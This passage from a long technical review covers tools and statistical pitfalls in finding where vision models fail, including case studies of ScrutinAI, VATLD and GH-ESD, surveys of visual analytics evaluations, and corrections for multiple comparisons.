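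Such mistakes can hide a weakness. Let $S$ be the people who really are young and $C$ the people whom CLIP labels as young. The labelled group's error rate is a mixture:

$$p(e|C) = p(e|C,S)\,p_C + p(e|C,\neg S)\,(1-p_C)$$

The label's precision, $p_C$, is the share of people with the label who belong in the group. If a detector misses 30 percent of young pedestrians and 5 percent of adults, a "young" label with a precision of 0.42 gives an observed miss rate of $0.42 \times 30 + 0.58 \times 5 = 15.5$ percent, about half the true rate.

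If the precision of the "adult" label is also known, the true rate can be recovered:

$$p(e|S) = \frac{p(e|C)\,p_{\neg C} - p(e|\neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

With an "adult" precision of 0.97, the observed miss rate for adults is 5.75 percent, and the formula gives the original 30 percent for young pedestrians.

On the celebrity portraits, the correction helped but was imprecise. The network failed on 69 percent of women in hats. The estimate from the uncorrected CLIP labels was 38 percent, and the correction raised it to 61. For people in hats without beards, the correction overestimated the failure rate at 69 percent, when the true rate was 51. Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer an overestimate to an underestimate on safety grounds.

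The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested model. The experiments showed that this is not always true, which is unsurprising, since a pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both models to recognize.

Vision-language models take images as well as text and can describe images in words, so they are not restricted to fixed columns. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan et al., 2025) uses one to describe the errors of object detectors. It clusters the errors by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. The vision-language model then answers set questions about each error, a language model generates up to ten follow-up questions, and the answers are condensed into an explanation. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. A wider view of the image showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, a detail that hardly anyone would have created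 a column for.

VISLIX still has an interactive display where experts can correct a slice or its explanation and test slices of their own. Yan and colleagues use automation because experts cannot anticipate every important slice, and they involve experts because an algorithm may not cover every situation that experts care about.

### Machines that propose what might matter

In the original argument, choosing the properties required knowledge of the world. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for this step. The model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, based on a short description of the detection task. It also draws conditions from captions of the test images.

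A vision-language model then scores how well each object meets each condition. The score uses the raw values, $z$, that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

GH-ESD keeps a condition only if the detector's errors become more frequent as $c$ rises. In the published examples, dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test and very distant cars did not. Cars largely hidden by trees appeared too rarely for the test to be conclusive. Rare conditions may still be dangerous, so someone should collect more images when a result is inconclusive.

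To evaluate the method, three experienced vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 weak slices, plus another 21 for a segmentation model, which marks the outlines of objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to these slices. For detection, Zhang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with HiBug2, which tags objects and searches combinations of up to three tags, much like the search in the 15,184-slice example.

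| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of proposals that matched an expert slice | 74% | 36% |
| Share of expert slices found | 90% | 71% |
| Correct images among the ten ranked highest for a slice | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Most of this performance came from the language model's general knowledge. On the last measure, the conditions the model proposed from the task description alone scored 6.2 out of ten, compared with 2.1 for those drawn from the captions. This is strong evidence that a model, and not only a person, can suggest which properties might matter.

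The evaluation has two weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro both helped to produce the proposals and judged whether they matched an expert slice. The benchmark also cannot measure whether software finds errors that the experts missed, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the expert slices. The results therefore show how well software reproduces the findings of three specialists, but not whether it would find more or less than an analyst working on a new model. Zhang and colleagues say that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and they expect the field to need to combine automated discovery more closely with human reasoning.

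Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, try to automate the search for failures. They use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce a questioner that adapts its questions to a vision-language model's replies and elicits wrong answers. They argue that manual search is costly, and biased because people notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details. If so, relying on human knowledge to guide an analysis limits what it can find.

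### Can people use the slices?

Even a good slice helps little if people misread it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people interpret slices, using 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning. For each of 12 sets of 20 photographs, each student described the kind of image on which the model seemed to fail. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were randomly chosen errors.

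The researchers then gathered images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the same kind of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51 percent of those were correct. The rate was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

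Three students described each slice. For the slices from the two algorithms, all three descriptions were equivalent only 25 percent of the time, and all three differed 30 percent of the time. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were no more likely to be correct, at 60 percent, than descriptions of the algorithms' slices overall, at 61 percent.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so a slice can contain a group's failures and leave out its successes. Twenty missed giraffes behind trees look like a clear pattern, but the model may find most giraffes behind trees.

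In the students' results, 39 percent of the checked descriptions of the algorithms' slices were wrong. This counts against the assumption that an automated result becomes reliable once a person has interpreted it. The results also cast doubt, at least for Domino and PlaneSpot, on Fahmy and colleagues' claim that inspecting HUDD's clusters requires no particular skill.

The experiment did not test visual analytics, though. The participants were students, not experts in the application, and they saw a fixed grid of pictures. Several wanted to see the model's performance on more images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a description. An interactive tool could let users do both.

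### What is left for people

Software can now describe images, search combinations of attributes, and suggest and test possible weaknesses, but people still check samples of its work. Gannamaneni and colleagues needed human judgements to estimate the precision of CLIP's labels, because they could not tell from CLIP's output alone how often it was wrong. To limit the effort, they checked only 60 images per attribute. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) also limits human labelling, by having an algorithm choose which examples to submit to a person. The person then confirms whether those examples belong to an error slice.

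Deciding which failures matter is a different kind of task. Konforti and colleagues rank slices automatically with the score

$$SI = \rho \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(MC + \frac{1+SC}{2}\right)$$

where $MC$ measures how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer, $SC$ measures how alike the images are, and $\rho$ lowers the score of very small slices. The score is meant to find informative slices, and nothing in it represents harm. A neat cluster of confused bird species could rank above a looser cluster of missed melanomas.

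A developer could add a weight for harm, and a language model could propose the weights, but the main obstacle is accountability. Someone must have the authority to decide how many missed adults in the distance are as serious as one missed child near the car, and must be able to defend that decision to the people at risk.

People often make such decisions before the search begins. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who took up few pixels, partly because they are usually far away and partly because size would otherwise have dominated the results. That is reasonable for most of these pedestrians, but some take up few pixels because a parked car hides most of their body. The search cannot find a weakness among pedestrians the filter has removed.

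Judging whether a label is fair also requires both ability and accountability. In ScrutinAI's case study, Haedecke and colleagues called it "unfair" to penalise a detector for missing almost invisible pedestrians who were labelled as belonging to the most critical safety category. A program could flag these cases by counting visible pixels, and a current vision-language model might well notice that HUDD's gaze labels had no "straight ahead" option. The right response depends on the purpose of the test. Excluding a barely visible pedestrian gives a fairer measure of the detector, but that pedestrian may be about to step in front of the car. The system may need another camera, and someone has to take responsibility for that judgement.

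Humans make the final judgement purely because someone must be accountable for it. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) cites ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions fall short even though nothing has broken. Under this standard, meeting a numerical accuracy target is not enough. Engineers remain liable for dangerous situations that are underrepresented in the test set, and a more capable algorithm would not change that.

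The rule allows engineers to rely on an automated search for weaknesses, as they rely on other calculations, provided they can explain why its results deserve trust and what it may have missed. A ranked list of slices gives them little basis for that explanation. They need to be able to open the images behind a slice, question its labels and try a different grouping.

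## What have analysts found with these tools, and do the tools improve models?

Haedecke and colleagues built ScrutinAI for this kind of work, and their 2022 case study follows one analysis from the first query to the final report. The detector they studied was an intermediate version of a modified SSD, which looks for objects at many positions and sizes in a single pass over the image. It was trained on computer-generated street scenes made for KI Absicherung, a German research project on the safety of automated driving. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the study is now more useful for learning how an analyst works than for learning what detectors miss.

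### Forty missed pedestrians

The project had given every pedestrian in the images a safety category. Category 1 was for those most dangerous to miss, chiefly people close to the car. The analyst typed a query for category 1 pedestrians whom the detector had missed even though nothing stood in front of them, and found forty.

The analyst suspected that position in the image was a factor, and plotted the forty people by how far left or right they stood. All but four were at the edges. The frame cut off most of the people at the edges and left them barely visible, but the metadata listed them as unoccluded, presumably because no object in the scene was hiding them.

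A second plot showed horizontal position against the number of visible pixels. It separated the slivers at the edges from some much larger figures that the detector had also missed. The analyst drew a box around the points for these larger figures to bring up the pictures. The detector had found people sitting in a tree or hiding behind one, but had missed a large figure standing in the middle of the image.

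The analyst concluded from this that the detector performed poorly on some large pedestrians, and that the category 1 labels on almost invisible people made the evaluation unfair. The conclusion about the labels is well supported, since anyone who opens the images can see the problem. The one about large pedestrians is harder to judge because the query returned only misses, so we can't tell how many large pedestrians the detector found. Haedecke and colleagues don't give the total, though an analyst could get it by removing one condition from the query.

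The analyst reported both findings to the people responsible for the data, the metrics and the model. Haedecke and colleagues write that this "successfully led to improvements for the next project release." They don't describe the changes or give scores from before and after, so it is unclear whether the detector itself improved. Moving the barely visible pedestrians out of category 1 would raise the detector's score without changing the detector, while adding training images of large pedestrians, a remedy for the other finding, might improve the detector itself.

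When the analyst points at a pedestrian in a plot or an image, ScrutinAI shows an identifier for that type of figure, which makes it easy to notice when failures all involve the same figure. This feature would have been useful in the SMIRK test, where most of the filter's extra misses involved the construction worker.

The analyst in the 2022 study could only query properties that had a column. Haedecke and colleagues' longer 2023 version adds a second pedestrian case study and a search for similar images. With such a search, an analyst who finds one odd failure can look for others like it before anyone has named the property they share. The 2023 version also lists auditors, along with analysts, as intended users.

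### When the labels are in dispute

Unfair labels were easy to spot in the pedestrian study, but they are harder to spot in medical images because the experts who write the labels may disagree about what an image shows. *Using ScrutinAI for visual inspection of DNN performance* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) examines a network that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Three senior radiologists had independently labelled each of the 490 test scans. A fourth set of labels combined the judgements of three other specialists, and the study treats it as a fourth radiologist's.

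ScrutinAI lets the user choose which column counts as the correct answer, and recalculates the scores at once. The network was right on 92.4 percent of scans when measured against the fourth radiologist, and 88 percent when measured against the third. Its outputs were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the choice of radiologist.

Görge and colleagues then grouped the scans by how many of the four radiologists had seen a haemorrhage.

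| Radiologists who saw a haemorrhage | Scans | Network also reported one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 12% |

The shares here come from the published counts, which don't match the 61 and 44 percent that the paper gives for the last two groups. The downward trend is clear with either set of figures, and the number of radiologists who agreed had a correlation of 0.91 with the network's prediction.

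Görge and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement among labellers makes it harder for a network to learn. That may be right, but the pattern could appear even with perfect labels, because large, obvious bleeds are easy for both radiologists and networks, and faint ones are hard for both. The low shares at the bottom of the table aren't necessarily failures either, since the network may be right to agree when three radiologists out of four see nothing. Training a second network on a single radiologist's labels and comparing the two could separate these explanations. Görge and colleagues proposed this experiment but left it for later.

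They also found that the network seemed to mistake epidural bleeding for subdural bleeding. The two are very close together on a scan, because epidural bleeding lies outside the brain's tough outer membrane and subdural bleeding lies just beneath it. Of the 13 scans labeled as having epidural bleeding, the network predicted epidural bleeding in only one and subdural bleeding in 11. In the example they show, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the network covers the right area, which suggests that the network detected the bleed but misclassified it.

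The conclusion that the network never learned to distinguish epidural from subdural bleeding is based on fewer scans than it seems to be. Only seven scans had an epidural label and no subdural one. If both counts use the same labels, the other six scans had both kinds of bleeding, so "subdural" was a correct answer for them. That leaves between five and seven scans in which the network named the wrong kind. In four of the seven scans labeled only epidural, at least one radiologist had also marked subdural bleeding. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are too small to be representative. They suggest that the network had seen too few epidural cases in training, but they did not retrain it.

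### Tools that learn their own descriptions

ScrutinAI needs a table that people or a simulator fill in. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020), a tool for examining a traffic light detector at Bosch, avoids this by training a second neural network to describe the lights, so people don't have to record whether each one is bright, dim or partly in shadow. The study used a public collection of real street scenes, with 13,486 labelled traffic lights in the test images.

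This second network compresses a small picture of a traffic light into 32 numbers and then tries to redraw the picture from them. Its training also encourages each number to capture a separate visual property. An analyst can find out what a number stands for by changing it and seeing how the redrawn picture changes. One number might make the light darker, and another might shift it from green to red.

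An analyst can draw a loop around a group of lights that the detector was unsure about and ask what sets them apart. Let $S$ be 1 for a light inside the loop and 0 for any other, and let $Z_k$ be the $k$-th of the 32 numbers. The tool ranks the numbers by their mutual information with the selection,

$$I(Z_k; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z_k),$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the cost-benefit formula. A high value means that knowing $Z_k$ removes much of the uncertainty about whether a light is in the selected group.

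Gou and colleagues worked for more than a year with four Bosch testing experts, two of whom also contributed to the research. The experts saw that the detector did worse on red lights than on green ones. It did poorly on very bright red lights, which were more common in the test images than in the training images, and on yellow lights. It also did poorly on dark lights whose colour was hard to make out, often because they were far away, in shadow or partly hidden.

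As in the pedestrian study, some apparent errors were faults in the data. When the experts selected confident detections that matched no label, they found real traffic lights that the labellers had overlooked. Among the less confident detections, they found pedestrian signals and the rear lights of cars.

He, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Where Can We Help?*, took a similar approach with VASS, a tool for segmentation models. VASS learns a description of an object's position, size and shape relative to the scene around it. They applied it to pedestrians and to lost cargo on the road, and report that the models improved in both cases.

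Haedecke and colleagues regard VATLD and VASS as the tools most similar to their own, but argue that columns defined by people are easier to understand and more robust than learned descriptions. For example, low values of the seventh number in VATLD's learned description correspond to bright red lights, and middle values correspond to lights of ambiguous colour, so an analyst can't simply call it "brightness" or "colour". A column headed "night" is easier to interpret. However, learned descriptions require no labelling and can reveal properties that nobody thought to list. None of these studies ran both kinds of tool on the same detector, so they don't test the claim about robustness. The CLIP-labelled table of Gannamaneni and colleagues falls between the two approaches.

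### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools rely more on large pretrained models to label images, which moves some of the analyst's work from checking the detector to checking the labels. *VISTA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual analytics tool for improving labels generated by models such as CLIP and LLaVA. The earlier case studies suggest this is a good use of an analyst's time, since analysts found problems with the labels in the pedestrian, brain scan and traffic light studies. *VibE* (2025) continues the older work with a workflow for analysing the errors of vision models by subgroup.

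VISLIX uses a language model to explain a detector's errors, which gives the analyst explanations to check as well. Its supplement, Yan (2025), shows sample explanations for individual errors from four detectors, with the clearly wrong ones highlighted in red. The model that looks at the image is instructed to admit when it doesn't know and not to imagine things that aren't there, but this evidently doesn't prevent every mistake. An analyst who reads only the explanation can't notice these mistakes.

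Another difficulty the case studies share is connecting local and global explanations. A heatmap for one brain scan is local because it concerns a single output, while "the network confuses epidural with subdural bleeding" is global because it concerns the network's general behaviour. *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (Haedecke, 2026), a thesis, develops ways to connect the two in assessments of AI systems.

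### Did the traffic light detector get better?

The ScrutinAI studies offer little evidence on whether finding a model's faults leads to a better model, but Gou and colleagues retrained their detector and measured the result.

They used average precision, a standard score for detectors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, meaning that the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. With $TP$ for correct detections, $FP$ for false ones and $FN$ for missed lights,

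$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the first experiment, the experts addressed the shortage of bright red and yellow lights by using the second network to generate 940 new ones, pasting them into street scenes and training the detector further. The overall score rose from 0.478 to 0.493, and the score for red lights rose from 0.599 to 0.643. The gain on red lights is encouraging, but it might be smaller on new images, because the experts found the shortage by studying the same test images that Gou and colleagues later used to measure the improvement.

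The second experiment is closer to a comparison of working with and without an analyst. An algorithm took traffic lights that the detector had found and altered their 32 numbers, within limits, to make the detector fail. It succeeded with almost 94 percent of them. The changes affect properties such as darkness or colour, so the results look like traffic lights that a car might encounter. Many other adversarial images differ from the original only by imperceptible noise.

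Gou and colleagues then trained two new versions of the detector. The automated version used 3,401 of the altered lights. The guided version used the same 3,401 plus another 1,242. The algorithm produced these extra lights after the experts had directed it towards dark, ambiguous lights and set it to vary other properties. All scores except the original detector's are averages over five training runs.

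| | Original | Automated | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images, all lights | 0.478 | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| Green | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.716 |
| Yellow | 0.560 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| Red | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| Altered test images, all lights | 0.368 | 0.528 | 0.564 |

The guided version scores best overall on both kinds of image, and Gou and colleagues conclude that the experts' knowledge improved the detector. There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

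The guided version was trained on 37 percent more altered lights. A fairer comparison would have given the automated version another 1,242, chosen without the experts' advice. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the guidance or the extra examples helped.

On ordinary images, the two versions' scores also differ by only 0.014, about the same as the standard deviations across five training runs of each version (0.014 and 0.013). By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The gap on altered images is much less likely to be due to chance, but those test images came from the same algorithm as the extra training images.

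Finally, the guided version's higher overall score on ordinary images comes entirely from yellow lights. It did worse than the original detector on green lights and no better on red. The published figures fit a simple average over four classes (green, yellow, red and switched off), with a zero for the last, so each colour counts equally however many lights of that colour there are. If the average had weighted each colour by its number of lights, the guided version would have scored below the original detector whenever green lights outnumbered yellow ones by more than about 5.5 to one. That ratio is quite plausible, because a traffic light is yellow for only a few seconds. Missing a red light is arguably the most dangerous error, and the modest first experiment did better on red lights than either version in the second.

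Bosch used VATLD in its testing platform, which at least suggests that the testers thought it was worth having. They found the visual summary most useful because they had so much data. They also called some of the views "overwhelming" and asked for a way to track quality across data sets and model versions.

### What the published studies measured

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined whether work in this field usually tests its claims. They analysed 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, spending two to three hours on each. They included only papers that explained how the tool could change a machine learning system and that reported some form of evaluation, so the sample should have been a good place to look for evidence of improvement.

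| What the paper contains | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or worked example | 52 |
| An action that follows from a finding, real or hypothetical | 42 |
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took, as opposed to the tool's makers | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the machine learning system | 19 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

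Some of the effects were substantial. In one paper, an expert used the tool and then added a component called batch normalisation to a network, and the network's error fell by 9 percent. But more than 60 percent of the papers gave no concrete evidence that their tool had affected the system it was meant to improve.

Subramonyam and Hullman describe an analyst who saw that the classes "knitwear" and "sweater" were heavily mixed in a set of training images, and another who confirmed that a network told black bears from brown bears by their colour. A third analyst examined a program that was learning the video game *Breakout*, and saw that it spent 31 percent of 25,000 steps moving the paddle left and 47 percent moving it right without earning any reward. Each finding suggests a possible change, but testing whether it would help takes another training run.

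The people and the data also limit how far the results apply. The early studies of what users needed had between 2 and 20 participants. In several papers, experts who had helped design the tool later evaluated it, and in three, the experts included the authors. Only five papers involved both machine learning specialists and specialists in the subject the model was for.

Many demonstrations used standard image collections. Nine papers used ImageNet, a large set of photographs; seven used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes; and six used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Researchers have studied these collections for years, so a tool can look successful by showing patterns its makers already knew about. One surveyed paper acknowledges that MNIST was too simple to teach its users much about diagnosing or refining a model.

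Subramonyam and Hullman call a typical case study an "existence proof" because it shows that a tool helped, or seemed to help, at least once. Showing that the tool helps on average would take more cases and a baseline of what experts achieve without it. Readers also need to know how hard the researchers had to search for a good example, which few papers report. Subramonyam and Hullman object when researchers draw general conclusions from case studies and when later papers cite this work as proof of "great success," but they don't fault a young field for using case studies while it is still trying out designs.

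### What can a count of actions show?

Three years later, Xing and colleagues reached a much more confident conclusion from a larger sample of 184 systems presented between 2016 and 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference. For each system, they recorded whether people had used what they learned from it to change a machine learning workflow.

| Reported action | Share of systems | Number |
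|---|---|---|
| A concrete action within the tool | 60.3% | 111 |
| An action outside the tool, such as writing code | 12.5% | 23 |
| An action that the authors only envisioned | 12.0% | 22 |
| None | 15.2% | 28 |

People most often changed hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. They also changed the features a model uses, selected training samples and edited data. Xing and colleagues conclude that the survey provides "unequivocal evidence showing the merits" of visual analytics in machine learning.

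The counts are probably reliable. Six people did the coding, and when two of them independently coded the same 41 papers, they agreed 94 percent of the time. But the counts record what people did with the tools and don't measure whether the models improved. Each of the 134 actions, inside or outside the tools, counts as one whether it made a model better or worse.

The choice of papers also favours a high count. Xing and colleagues excluded work without human interaction in the machine learning workflow, and empirical studies without a concrete system. These exclusions suit the survey's main purpose, which was to examine how people pass their knowledge to a model. But they leave a sample of systems designed for human intervention, described in papers by the people who built them. Researchers rarely publish sessions in which an expert used their tool and found nothing.

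Xing and colleagues, including Chen, use Chen and Golan's cost-benefit ratio to argue on theoretical grounds that displays combined with statistics serve developers better than statistics alone. Their survey illustrates the theory but does not test it, because they did not measure the benefit or the cost for the systems it covers.

The counts support the narrower claim that developers can often act on what these tools show them. In 23 systems, people made the change outside the tool, most often by setting parameters, writing code or entering data directly. Xing and colleagues suggest that the tools don't yet support this work, or that developers prefer to program. They also found that the tools help mainly with evaluating finished models and less with preparing data or training.

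To test the benefit directly, researchers would give two groups of engineers the same detector, data and number of hours. One group would use a visual analytics tool, and the other would use ordinary scripts or an automated search for weak slices. The researchers would then retrain the detector on each group's proposals, adding equal numbers of examples, and compare the results on images neither group had seen. Neither the ScrutinAI studies nor the VATLD experiment did this. Some of the eight papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey that measured users' performance recorded speed or accuracy on set tasks. These measurements are easier to arrange but do not show that the model improved.

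The outcome of such a test would also depend on how the engineers used the tool. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes a study in which participants used new tools to look for flaws in an AI system's decision-making. They found some on their own, but found markedly more once the researchers told them to use the tools in a more structured and rigorous way. The study compared two ways of using the same tools, so it can't show what participants would have found without them. But it does suggest that a disappointing result could come from poor instructions as easily as from a poor tool.

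## What leads an analyst to a wrong conclusion?

Searching harder turns up more real flaws, but also more patterns that exist only by chance. Analysts can mistake these patterns for flaws even when their tool works perfectly. The display can also mislead them. A projection may show groups that barely exist in the data, and an explanation of a model may persuade people who have misunderstood it.

### Patterns in random data

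A charity gives its new donors a different gift each year, and about half of them usually donate again. An analyst at the charity looks at ten charts, one for each year. Nine look ordinary, but the other shows that noticeably more donors came back in the year the gift was a USB drive. A statistical test on that year gives a p-value of 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 3 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the analyst would conclude that the USB drive worked.

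Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) made up this example in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* and generated its data at random, so the gifts had no effect. The test treats the year as the only one the person looked at. Across ten years of random data, the chance that at least one year passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

A search for weak slices involves far more comparisons. Testing the 15,184 slices in the earlier twelve-attribute example at the 5 percent level would give about 759 false alarms on average if no slice were weak. Because many slices share members, the false alarms would tend to cluster, but the average would be the same. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) warns that tools that automatically try combinations until something interesting appears make the problem worse if they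 ignore the number of tests.

People who only look at charts run the same risk, because each time they look, they compare the chart with what they expected to see. To measure how often this misleads them, Zgraggen and colleagues gave 28 university students an interactive tool with linked brushing and filters. All the students had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis. Each spent up to 15 minutes exploring a table of 300 or 1,000 invented records about either shopping or sleep, and wrote down "any reliable observations." The researchers had built certain correlations into the data and left the other attributes unrelated, so they could mark each observation as true or false.

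On average, 62.5 percent of a participant's observations were false. Almost all the errors were false reports of a pattern, such as a link between age and spending. Participants were wrong 74 percent of the time when they reported a pattern and about 2 percent of the time when they reported that there was none.

The researchers then went through a recording of each session with the participant, using eye-tracking data to reconstruct the comparisons that had led to nothing. There were about 22 per person, compared with five or six reported observations. Knowing about these silent comparisons made it possible to compare three ways of checking the reports:

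| How the observations were checked | Share of accepted patterns that were false |
|---|---|
| No check | 74% |
| Tests on the same data, counting only reported observations | 11% |
| Tests on the same data, counting silent comparisons as well | about 5–6% |
| Tests on newly generated data | about 5–6% |

Most of the improvement came from testing at all. The same-data tests still let through twice as many false patterns as their 5 percent target allowed because of the number of comparisons. But most of the students' mistakes would have failed even those tests, so the students' main error was misjudging how much random data can vary.

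The 74 percent figure shouldn't be applied directly to safety engineers. The data were invented, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject to dismiss an implausible pattern, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Zgraggen and colleagues say the error rate may vary greatly with the user, the tool and the data.

### Do people become more careful when mistakes cost them?

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, added penalties for wrong answers. They showed 180 paid participants the profits of 20 shops from each of several regions and asked which regions were profitable across all 200 of their shops. Participants earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable, lost 150 for wrongly marking one, and lost 40 for overlooking a profitable region. They made 12, 16 or 20 of these decisions at a time.

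One group saw only a dot for each shop. Another saw the average with a 50 percent confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, and a third saw a curve of how likely different averages were. Of the regions participants called profitable, 39 percent were false discoveries in the interval group and 34 percent in the curve group. A simple statistical rule that ignored the number of regions got roughly 45 percent wrong, and the group with dots did worse than that.

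Showing uncertainty seems to help, although all three groups missed the 25 percent target that the points were designed to encourage. Participants didn't become stricter when they had more regions to judge. Only two of the 180 described a strategy that took the whole set of graphs into account or applied a stricter standard from the start. More became cautious after losing points, and nine said they guessed at random to some extent.

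Sarma and colleagues compare their results with the "over 60 percent" from the earlier study. The 74 percent for reported patterns is the more comparable figure, since both are shares of claimed discoveries that were false. But the two tasks differ too much to credit the whole improvement to penalties or better charts. Participants in the later study answered a fixed question about each graph, while the students chose what to look for.

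A search for weak slices would also need different penalties for false alarms and misses. A false alarm wastes an hour of looking at images, but a missed weakness may lead to a death, so an analyst should accept many false alarms while searching. Any pattern reported as fact has to meet a stricter standard.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With $M$ tests and an overall level of $\alpha$, a slice counts as weak only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/M$. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most

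$$M \cdot \frac{\alpha}{M} = \alpha.$$

For 15,184 slices and an overall significance level of 5 percent, the corrected threshold is about 0.0000033. With a threshold this strict, the test can miss real weaknesses. If a detector normally misses 5 percent of pedestrians, it would typically miss ten in a slice of 200. The test flags the slice at 16 misses without the correction and at 27 with it. The slice for dark clothing at night, with 60 misses, would still be flagged easily. But if the detector missed 10 percent of the people in another slice of the same size, twice the normal rate, the uncorrected test would flag that slice about 86 percent of the time and the corrected one only about 7 percent.

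The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(M)}$, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q,$$

and flags the first $k$ slices. With $q = 0.05$, about one flagged slice in twenty may be a false alarm. This suits a search whose results someone will check anyway. Bonferroni makes more sense when a single false alarm would be expensive.

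Both corrections need a value for $M$, which an analyst rarely knows after an afternoon of exploring charts. Zgraggen and colleagues counted the comparisons people had made, which required eye-tracking and a long interview. *VizRec* (2018), a framework for recommending charts, instead fixes the set of possible charts in advance and corrects for all of them. This stricter correction is justified because each result influences which chart the analyst opens next, so 30 charts chosen along the way are more likely to produce a false discovery than 30 chosen beforehand.

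Software could count some of the comparisons an analyst makes. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* proposes that the tool attach a default statistical test to the user's actions, so that filtering a chart automatically tests whether the filtered group differs from the rest. Each test draws on an error budget. But the tool has to guess what the user was comparing. Someone looking at two bar charts may be interested in their averages, their shapes or a single tall bar, and each needs a different test.

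It is still debatable whether looking at a chart counts as a test. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes the link to multiple comparisons as an analogy and discusses whether people who explore data are doing rough confirmatory analysis. In practice, a false pattern does little harm if the analyst treats it as a reason to open some images. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall that the statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory analysis, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

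### Testing on data the analyst hasn't seen

Testing on new data mostly removes the need to count earlier comparisons. An analyst who chooses one hypothesis and tests it once on new images does not need to correct for the thousands of slices examined earlier, because the new images did not influence the choice. *VizRec* calls testing on an independent sample the simplest and safest method, but notes that it is impractical when there are many candidates and leaves less data for finding them.

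The loss is greatest for rare slices. If the analyst explores half of the 10,000 pedestrians in the earlier example and saves the rest, each half has about 100 people in dark clothing at night. That is plenty to confirm a 30 percent miss rate. But a 10 percent miss rate would produce about ten misses where the normal rate would give five, which is weak evidence. A simulator can easily generate more such scenes, but a team that relies on real footage has to film them.

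New images also have to differ from the earlier ones in the way the claim requires. SMIRK's makers could render another 10,000 frames of the same construction worker and confirm that the filter rejects him, but those frames would provide almost no evidence about other construction workers. Consecutive frames from one drive have a similar weakness, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

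A saved set of images provides a fresh test only until someone acts on the results. If a hypothesis fails and the analyst studies the failures to form a better one, the new hypothesis needs to be tested on different images, because the saved ones have become part of the exploration. The improved score for red lights in the VATLD study was not checked on fresh images in this way.

### How t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate clusters

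A red patch in a t-SNE picture raises a further question, since the algorithm may have made the patch look more separate than it is. To decide how close image $j$ is to image $i$, t-SNE computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their vectors. The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each image so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then combines $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ into the $p_{ij}$ that it tries to reproduce on the screen.

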